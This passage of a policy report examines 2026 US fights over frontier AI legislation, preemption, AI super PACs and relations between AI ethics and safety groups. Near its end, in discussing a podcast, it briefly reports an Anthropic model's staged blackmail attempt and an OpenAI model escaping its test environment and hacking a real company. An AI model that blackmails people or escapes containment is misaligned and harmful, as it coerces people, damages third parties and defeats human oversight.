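Commentators also disagreed about the dropped whistleblower section. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called it the June draft's best-thought-out provision, though Bullock had called it seriously defective. The new bill gave the public a confidential channel for reporting incidents, but someone who used it would have had no federal protection from being fired. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) also notes that the verifiers' reports would have been exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

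### Praise from Encode, support from Public Knowledge

Within a week, Trahan's office had published praise from nine organisations in *What They're Saying*. Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Leicht said it was "actually worth going for, I think", because federal evaluation by outsiders would build capacity quickly and show what companies were doing with unreleased models. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it the strongest federal frontier bill so far.

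Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called it "meaningfully better" than the June draft and "very much a step in the right direction". He added that important issues remained and that Encode would keep working with the sponsors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

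A congressional office naturally picks the most favourable comments, and several of these people wanted changes. The choice of speakers is still informative, because they came from safety groups, research institutes and organisations that promote independent verification, and none came from a civil-rights organisation or union.

The clearest shift to support came from Public Knowledge, a consumer group on the ethics side. It had opposed the June draft because it would have kept states from passing even light rules on AI transparency. It then called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)" for controlling frontier AI, in an analysis by its lawyer Nicholas Garcia that Trahan's office quotes in *ICYMI*. Trahan's staff attribute the change to the narrower preemption, which left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. They have an interest in giving that explanation,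 but it fits Public Knowledge's objection in June.

### Who opposed the narrower bill

Hardly any prominent group campaigned against the FRONTIER Act by name, though ARI came closest. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson acknowledged that the sponsors had met some of the critics' concerns, then listed serious faults. The bill would preempt state laws immediately, but the market for federal verification would take years to develop. Careless drafting might extend the preemption to patient and consumer safety laws. The preemption had no end date, employees had no protected way to report violations, and companies would make the initial decision about whether a risky model's benefits justified its release.

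The bill did leave a gap in timing. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to write the main rules and developers at least a year to publish a framework. Illinois's audits were due to begin in 2028, so the preemption might have cancelled them before any licensed federal verifier had started work. Still, Carson wanted Congress to fix the bill rather than drop it.

The large civil-rights organisations had already taken a position incompatible with the bill, though they did not mention it. On 16 July, five days before the announcement, The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) asked a panel of House Democrats to keep "any preemption language" out of AI legislation. Its 30 signatories also wanted compulsory bias testing, independent audits for discrimination in areas such as housing and credit, and a right for individuals to sue. They asked Congress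 to write liability for disparate impact into law because the administration was trying to abolish it. Without that liability, a rejected tenant would have to prove that a company meant to discriminate, which is nearly impossible when the decision came from software.

ARI signed that letter, but Encode, FLI and the other well-known safety groups did not. This was one of the few cases in which an organisation allied with the safety camp formally supported the civil-rights movement's main demands on AI, and ARI gained little for frontier policy by doing so. The signatories wanted no preemption at all, but within days ARI was asking for preemption with better timing and an expiry date.

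On 5 August, the Leadership Conference's technology centre and seven other organisations criticised a different set of bills, which would have improved privacy for people under 18 and which a Senate committee was considering that day. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) called the session a missed opportunity and stated that "Guardrails absent civil rights protections are not meaningful guardrails." The FRONTIER Act had no civil-rights protections either, so it would fail that standard, but the organisations did not say so. They may have thought that the bill was unlikely to pass with only four or five sponsors, or that it was not worth a dispute with their allies because it left discrimination laws intact.

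They also had more urgent threats to deal with. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Colorado had already replaced that act in May with a weaker one based mainly on notices, while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The FRONTIER Act would have left state discrimination laws in place without protecting them from the administration.

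### Did any group accept a deal that its partners rejected?

The June draft came closest to offering frontier safety rules in exchange for state powers, and nobody accepted it. It contained the most serious federal safety rules to date but threatened state laws that other groups had backed. The safety groups that spoke publicly about it rejected it. Their refusal shows that the federal rules weren't enough to win their support, but it doesn't prove loyalty to the other groups, because state laws the safety groups had backed were at risk too.

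The FRONTIER Act is a less clear case. In May, Encode had joined a letter asking Trahan to reject any deal that preempted state law, but in July it praised this bill, which would have preempted some state laws. The Tech Oversight Project and the parents' groups on the May letter could fairly have felt that Encode had acted without them. However, Encode did not go as far as endorsing the bill, and the savings clauses covered the kinds of law the letter was meant to defend, on children and on the use of AI. The state laws the bill would have preempted were mostly ones Encode had helped to pass.

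Public Knowledge, a consumer group, went further than Encode by backing the bill, but it had signed neither the May letter nor the June one, so it broke no promise. Its support was the clearest acceptance of a preemption deal that the civil-rights organisations had ruled out. The groups split over whether to judge preemption by what it displaced or reject it on principle, rather than along the old line between ethics and safety.

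In September, Encode, FLI, ARI and Public Knowledge signed the letter asking Senate leaders for a federal floor, returning to terms their partners had offered Trahan in May. A narrow deal could still have hurt those partners indirectly. A safety group whose own rules were secure in federal law would have had less reason to help in the next fight, which might be over hiring or housing laws.

Axios reported in June that Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act and measures against deepfakes. Child-safety groups would have had to decide whether to give up state frontier and discrimination laws for something they had wanted for years. Congress had passed no such package by the end of November.

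### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House in the midterm elections, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced its preemption clause with what she called "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. In July she had promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, but floor preemption would not provide one because states could still set stricter rules.

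This largely removes the trade. Safety groups would get federal rules and keep the stronger parts of the state laws, and civil-rights groups would have much less to fear from the precedent. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective, which will not always be obvious. If a federal rule gave developers longer than New York's 72 hours to report an incident but covered more kinds of incident, a developer could argue in court that New York's law was weaker.

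The change also takes away what the bill's other supporters wanted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national rulebook, was not among the organisations that praised the July version, and a floor offers it even less. Obernolte spent more than a year trying to limit state regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute notes that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill from the new Congress.

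The FRONTIER Act had not become law by the start of December 2026. Trahan had not released the full text of the revision by 29 November, and the old Congress had a few weeks left. Bills that have not passed by early January expire, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the act in a House with a Democratic majority.

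## How far do shared opponents, funders and outside partners explain the cooperation?

Shared opponents explain much of the cooperation between AI ethics and AI safety groups, and parents' groups and unions explain much of its breadth. Funding explains less. It partly explains how a few small safety groups could campaign in several states at once, but critics have not shown that donors chose the bills.

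### The industry's political committees and their rivals

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network had raised more than $140 million by October 2026, according to Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, although Brockman had just withdrawn a $25 million donation under pressure from tech workers.

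Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, formed super PACs to support candidates who want stricter AI rules, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of their network, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026) reports that a much smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, launched the same month with $5 million from tech workers and unions.

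| Network | Notable backers | Aim | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light rules and federal preemption | Over $140 million |
| Public First | Anthropic and its chief executive | Stricter rules | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Guardrails Alliance | Teachers' unions, Working Families Party, tech workers | Stricter rules and less industry money in politics | $5 million at launch |

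AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Most of it went into primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counts $50.7 million in primary spending by Leading the Future and Public First, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Stan's figures are slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained little from beating him.

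Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the donors agree with him and stop spending, the ethics and safety groups will lose an opponent that has been very useful to their cooperation.

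### Did pressure on one camp bring help from the other?

Some ethics-side groups defended Bores, the author of a frontier law, against the campaign to defeat him. Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000 on two videos about the industry's effort to defeat him, as Wimbish reports in *The American Prospect*. That was less than 2% of what Public First spent on Bores. The alliance's funders include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party and UltraViolet Action, which campaigns on gender justice. One of the videos told voters that "AI oligarchs" and a Trump donor were trying to buy the seat, which is a reason to vote for Bores that doesn't depend on one's view of catastrophic risk.

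In April 2026, the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organisations made a similar argument in a letter asking Democrats in Congress to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. The groups worked on children's safety, disability rights, technology accountability and AI safety. *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (Tech Oversight Project, 2026) quotes their warnings about harm to children, threats to jobs and the network's ties to President Trump. By October, Greg Casar, leader of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted to make the network "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby, according to *'Stand With the People'* (Common Dreams, 2026).

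OpenAI put more direct pressure on advocacy groups in 2025. Elon Musk was suing the company over its conversion into a for-profit business, and OpenAI used the case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the conversion. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation. OpenAI asked who funded their work and what they had written about its restructuring. It also asked Encode for all its documents on SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring.

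OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case and had not fully disclosed its funding (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards" (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). In those comments, OpenAI had asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought this could have exempted the largest companies from key duties.

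It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask FLI about Musk's money, since he had been a major donor. It was far-fetched to ask the Midas Project, which had one employee and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. OpenAI did not need a record of how Encode had lobbied for a bill to get an answer to either question. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, an OpenAI lawyer argued that the public should know whether the groups' backers owned stakes in competitors. Encode answered that Musk did not fund it and handed over no documents. Volunteer lawyers saved Encode thousands of dollars or more, but the Midas Project could not find an insurer afterwards.

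Some help did come from the ethics side. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which had not reported receiving a subpoena, accused OpenAI of "lawfare". But her organisation had already published a critical report on OpenAI with the Midas Project, so the subpoenas did not create that partnership. The San Francisco Foundation had its own dispute with OpenAI over the company's restructuring, because it wanted to protect assets that belonged to a charity. According to the foundation's *News Round-Up*, it and LatinoProsperity had led more than 50 organisations in asking California's attorney general to intervene. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that the subpoenas were a distraction from that issue. Neither Field nor Goldman quotes a civil-rights organisation defending the groups.

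Examples of safety groups helping an ethics group under attack are harder to find, partly because the industry chose Bores, the author of a frontier AI law, as its main target. Leading the Future's main demand, federal preemption, threatens both camps' state laws, so ethics groups that fought it were protecting themselves as well as Bores.

### Who pays for both kinds of work?

The best-documented donor to both kinds of work is Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. The Washington Examiner reports that Sneha Revanur said in 2023 that his philanthropies were Encode's main funders, and that grantmakers linked to him have continued to support the group. Omidyar's network also belongs to Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that has funded TechEquity. He therefore helps fund Encode, a sponsor of California's frontier bill, and, through the coalition, TechEquity, a sponsor of the state's discrimination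 bill, AB 1018. Yet Encode did not register support for AB 1018, so Omidyar's funding did not commit it to the ethics camp's agenda.

Secure AI Project has closer ties to AI safety donors. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and the project's policy director also worked there. The group does not disclose its donors.

The *Examiner* presents these links as evidence that money and staff from the left are behind campaigns for AI regulation in Republican-led states. It adds that Encode and Secure AI Project hired lobbyists from the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other, and apparently also shared a firm in Tennessee. In each state, the two groups registered lobbyists before a Republican introduced a bill, and the bills were similar.

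Adam Billen of Encode replied that his group worked with both parties. A spokesman for Secure AI Project said that voters overwhelmingly supported guardrails in every state where the group worked, and that this was probably why so many elected officials asked it for help.

The shared law firms and similar bills are good evidence that the two groups plan their campaigns together, but weak evidence that donors direct them. Beckstead may share his former employer's views without taking its instructions, and a donor who agrees with a group has little need to give it orders. Still, Secure AI Project's secrecy makes the charge hard to refute, and is awkward for an organisation that wants AI companies to disclose more.

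Money helps explain why the safety groups reappear from state to state while their partners change. A parents' group in Utah has no reason to hire a lobbyist in Nebraska, but a national group with a few large donors can hire one if it thinks the same bill might pass there.

### Why some partners distrust Anthropic's money

Anthropic, which also endorsed SB 53, gave Public First Action $20 million and had given no more by the end of June 2026, according to Axios. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections. This restriction has less effect than it appears to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for lobbying and other donors' money for campaigns. Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, separately spent $3.5 million supporting Bores.

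Adam Green, a founding board member of Guardrails Action, the lobbying arm of Guardrails Alliance, told Wimbish that Anthropic "doesn't have clean hands." He wants to warn voters that the companies behind Leading the Future threaten their jobs and children. Anthropic sells AI to employers, which makes it a poor messenger for that warning. It may also prefer rules that it already follows and that cost its competitors more. That possible motive is a reason to examine the rules carefully, but it doesn't make them bad.

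Other critics barely distinguish between the two networks. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that "these companies" had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for. Someone who opposes the industry's whole expansion would see both Anthropic and OpenAI as opponents, even when the two companies disagree over safety rules.

Carson brings this problem into the coalition because he helped found the network that Anthropic funds and also leads ARI, the safety camp's ally closest to the civil-rights organisations. ARI has not acted as Anthropic's spokesman, and it has criticised the leading developers' safety record. But many ethics advocates have suspected since 2023 that alarm about catastrophic risk serves AI companies, and a political network funded by a developer gives them a new reason to think so.

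### Parents, conservatives and unions

The two camps can find partners easily because regulation is popular. Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, cited a Gallup survey in her case against the moratorium. It found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security in place. Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

Parents' groups have been the most useful partners for safety groups, because legislators in both parties want to protect children. But bills on children can divide the ethics side. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring social media companies to remove features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the Electronic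 Frontier Foundation had urged a veto because the bill could cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". The foundation had supported SB 947 and been willing to support an amended SB 1047. The coalition could lose some of its civil-liberties members if it works more closely with parents' groups.

Conservatives are also divided. The Institute for Family Studies opposed the moratorium and endorsed a federal chatbot bill, but more than 40 mostly free-market organisations asked Congress for temporary preemption in January 2026. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) argues that a patchwork of state rules raises prices and hurts small companies. Stop Child Predators also signed the request, so not every child-safety group wants to protect state laws. The coalition's conservative partners are mainly those who distrust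 technology companies more than regulation.

Family conservatives can bring Republican votes, and civil-rights groups have signed letters with them, as the NAACP did with the Institute for Family Studies in June 2025. But many Republicans are wary of discrimination law, so these joint letters tend to leave out the subject civil-rights groups care about most.

Conservatives face the same difficulty with letters written for Democrats. The April letter against Leading the Future accused the AI industry of "helping ICE terrorize our communities", referring to the federal immigration agency. Few Republican legislators could work openly with the people who wrote it. The Washington Examiner noted that Encode had removed its own blog post criticising the agency.

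Unions seem better placed to bring civil-rights and safety groups together. In spring 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other organisations led a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation. *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2026) lists 42 signatories, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the National Action Network, Encode, FLI and ARI. The letter is about discrimination, surveillance and lost livelihoods and does not mention catastrophic risk.

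The workers' letter is the best evidence so far of leading safety groups supporting an agenda that belongs mainly to the ethics camp. But the letter also asked for a federal floor and criticised preemption, which gave safety groups a reason of their own to sign. FLI added its name only after Congress had received the letter. Supporting worker protections in general is also easier than campaigning for a particular bill such as AB 1018. And none of these safety groups signed the letter on AI in financial services that civil-rights organisations sent that September.

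### The child-safety deal with OpenAI

The clearest break among allies in California began after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Common Sense Media had sponsored with its allies' support. The break did not involve the old dispute between ethics and safety. After the veto, Common Sense Media planned to put its own measure before voters in November 2026, and OpenAI planned a rival measure that, according to CalMatters (2026), largely repeated existing law.

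On 9 January OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the measure would require companies to estimate users' ages, ban advertising aimed at children and stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with them. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* called the announcement a surprising turn of events.

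Some of Common Sense Media's partners objected to both the deal and the way it was made. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California warned legislators that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing protections. It covered only "severe harms", a term that they said excluded emotional distress caused by chatbots. John Bennett, CITED's director, complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates it had been working with, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. If voters approved the measure, legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change it, which could keep weak rules in place as the technology advanced.

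Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the country's strongest law on young people and AI, whether voters or legislators passed it. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had described the deal as strategic, saying he would use any political tool that got him most of what he wanted. This was a serious argument after the veto of AB 1064, because a ballot measure needs no governor's signature. A well-funded rival measure from OpenAI could also have defeated Steyer's own.

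The opposition grew in March, when EPIC (2026) and other organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They noted that at least seven families had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and wrote that "A company with this record does not get to write the rules". It then emerged that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to support the proposal (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*). Several people in the coalition formed to promote the proposal had not known about the money. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* reports that one nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out.

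The matter ended up in the legislature, as the critics had wanted. Newsom signed SB 1119, which Bauer-Kahan co-wrote, on 10 September. Besides requiring audits, the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, which it said built on its own work for the ballot measure. It is hard to tell whether the threat of a ballot measure helped SB 1119, the critics saved California from a weaker law, or both.

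Common Sense Media had accepted a separate deal with a shared opponent, which is one of the best signs that a coalition is tactical. All three organisations in the dispute belong to the ethics side and had supported both SB 53 and AB 1018 a few months earlier, but their long list of shared bills did not stop one of them from negotiating alone. The break did not last. Six days after Newsom signed SB 1119, Common Sense Media and the national Tech Oversight Project both signed the letter to Senate leaders on frontier safety.

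### Does Guardrails Action serve both agendas?

An electoral organisation serving both camps would be stronger evidence of an alliance than another letter, because it would have to decide which candidates to help and oppose. Guardrails Action and Guardrails Alliance are the closest examples. On its web page *Who we are*, the super PAC Guardrails Alliance describes a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives who have fought for civil rights.

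The page has much less about the two camps' main causes. It lists public concerns about corporate control of AI, money in politics, jobs, children and data centres, but neither algorithmic discrimination nor human extinction. Some of the organisation's funders also treat AI mainly as an economic issue. The Working Families Party promotes a programme for working people that it would fund by taxing the rich, according to Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026).

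On 7 October Guardrails Action and allied progressive groups sent candidates a list of demands and threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Guardrails Action, a super PAC, put some money behind the threat the same day, announcing $1.2 million of advertising against the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez.

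Curi reports that Leading the Future had supported all three. Gomez was also one of the Democrats whom the April letter had asked to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. The super PAC opposing them thus chose its targets by who was helping them, which suits a coalition whose members share an opponent but want different laws. Green told Wimbish that the aim was to turn the industry's spending "from an asset to a liability", a plan that depends on the industry continuing to spend.

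Guardrails Alliance gives unions and progressive groups a permanent organization for defending legislators who write frontier AI laws, as it defended Bores. It has not yet shown that it would defend a legislator who wrote a discrimination law as strongly. A candidate who supported strict frontier rules, opposed laws on hiring software and took no money from the industry would force it to choose between the two agendas.

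## Have the two camps' beliefs moved closer, or only their positions on bills?

Positions on bills have moved much further than beliefs. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety still rarely discuss each other's ideas, and the ethics camp's best-known critics of the existential-risk argument rejected it as firmly in autumn 2026 as they had in 2023. The clearest sign of movement comes from consumer groups that took little part in the original quarrel. Some safety advocates also oppose a broad alliance, for their own reasons.

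### How the two research fields treat each other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 3,555 papers collected up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They include preprints that no journal had reviewed.

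A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far a paper combines both fields' concerns in one framework. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high, and 1 and 2 as low, sorts the papers into four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What it involves | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
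|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Trying to discredit the other side | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Not engaging with the substance of the other side's views | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Acknowledging the other side while pursuing a separate agenda | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Mapping disagreements and looking for work to share | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

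Overall, 95.4% of the papers were scored as disengaged. (The figures leave out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.) Most of this disengagement probably isn't hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a refusal to engage, but the scores cannot detect a refusal. A paper on a technical flaw in robot learning counts as disengaged if it never mentions hiring discrimination, even though it had no reason to.

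The papers that mention the other field, about 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers, are more informative. Among these, 5.5% of the ethics papers were confrontational, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers. This fits Häggström's impression that most of the hostility came from the ethics side. Critical bridging was about equally common in both groups, at 4.8% for ethics and 5.4% for safety.

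The scoring has limits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 that it had called disengaged. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores when convinced. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent check. Also, if the model had overlooked bridging in just 2% of the disengaged papers, it would have missed about 67 of them, more than the 59 it found.

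Research papers are an imperfect guide to lobbying groups, because lobbyists need allies to win votes, while researchers build careers on new results within a field. The study also gives the four modes only as totals for the whole period, so it cannot show whether the fields were moving closer. Its papers predate the passage of SB 53.

Even so, compartmentalised coexistence describes the coalitions behind the state bills well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explain that groups in this mode can divide up the work and show regulators a united front without settling their deeper disagreements. The drawback is that problems involving both fields may get no attention from either.

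One of their smaller findings, on public oversight (including audits and incident reporting), bears directly on frontier bills. Oversight came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the fields, only one of the 21 ethics papers that did, and seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. The numbers are small, but they suggest that ethics scholars can attack safety researchers and still care about the same safeguards.

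Part of the divide may come from training more than beliefs. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human participants less than other researchers did, and to collaborate less across disciplines. Working together on a bill would do little to change that. The study recruited mainly through a conference for both fields, so its respondents were probably more open to the other side than most researchers.

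The existing links between the camps also depend on a few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations within a single camp rose from 83% to 90%. Encode plays a similar connecting role among the lobbying groups.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument was the ethics camp's main intellectual objection to working with safety groups, and part of it can be tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

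One group of participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

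Reading about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both the first and third experiments. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

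In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

These results are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about bias or misinformation. They fit Häggström's suggestion that the total attention people give to AI's dangers is not fixed. But the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, and participants could rate every danger highly without choosing between them. The distraction argument was largely about foundations and committee chairs, who have to divide limited money and time among issues. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on donors or legislators.

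California's 2025 session is a poor test of the distraction argument. The frontier bill passed and the discrimination bill stalled, which fits the argument, but the discrimination bill also faced far more opposition, and that is enough to explain the different outcomes.

### Ethics critics who still reject an alliance

Timnit Gebru has hardly changed her position. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports that she considers claims of existential risk overblown and sees them as a route to "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. She thinks executives advertise faulty products as all-powerful and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing law. When Duran interviewed her again in November for *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she criticised the environmental cost of data centres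 that she thinks are largely unnecessary.

Recent events gave her view some support. On 29 September, after weeks of warnings from AI executives, several of them joined President Trump at the White House to sign safety standards. The standards were voluntary (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*).

The charge of capture is much weaker against the frontier bills. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, and industry opposition helped remove the audits from SB 53. Two weeks before the White House ceremony, safety groups and their partners had asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory audits, the opposite of self-regulation. Still, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, so people who already suspect capture have some evidence to cite.

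Gebru also objects to the idea that a model can "go rogue". In a WIRED interview that Dave Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon, she asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She said that when a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly, and that builders need permits in the first place.

This is a good argument for holding companies responsible, and a safety advocate could accept nearly all of it. Requiring a permit before construction is stricter than anything in the California, New York or Illinois laws. The analogy is weaker on prediction because engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear, while developers cannot reliably foresee what a new model will do. This is why safety groups want testing and incident reports as well as liability.

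Emily Bender and Alex Hanna are more scathing. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, May 2026), they discussed a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the AI researcher David Krueger. Bender said she thought superintelligence would never exist. Hanna complained that Krueger's focus on autonomous systems took responsibility away from the officials and companies that decide where to use them.

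Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, made the most direct case against an alliance. She said progressives commit the "enemy of my enemy" fallacy when they conclude that effective altruists must be their friends because this group is feuding with the technology industry's right wing, which progressives dislike. She added that effective altruists' spending on primaries, fellowships and think tanks makes the mistake more tempting.

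Maréchal is right that a shared opponent does not make two groups friends, but they can support the same audit requirement without being friends. Her point about money is harder to answer, because a group that relies on a partner's donors may find it awkward to criticise that partner.

The podcast was weakest on what AI can do. Hanna dismissed Krueger's claim that leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code, but AI does now write most of it. Bender described an Anthropic model's much-publicised attempt at blackmail as interactive fiction, which was fair because the test was staged, but two months later an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked a real company.

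Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 critique that attention to future existential threats hides the harm AI already does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the critique as an example of radical confrontation. On the podcast, Maréchal described a more recent essay in which Torres classified kinds of "pro-extinction" thought, including the wish to replace human beings with machines. Some technologists may hold such views, but we can infer little from them about Encode or FLI, which campaign to prevent extinction.

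The AI Now Institute is harder to classify. It has kept away from the state frontier bills but, like DAIR, has signed a letter against federal preemption that mentions biological weapons. Both organisations have therefore sided with safety groups on preemption, but DAIR's Gebru and Hanna have not softened what they say about existential risk.

Other ethics groups take a middle position. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) as the sole focus of policy. It also finds weaknesses in longtermism and effective altruism when people apply them to politics. A group with that view could support a frontier bill without contradicting itself.

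### Safety advocates who want a narrower cause

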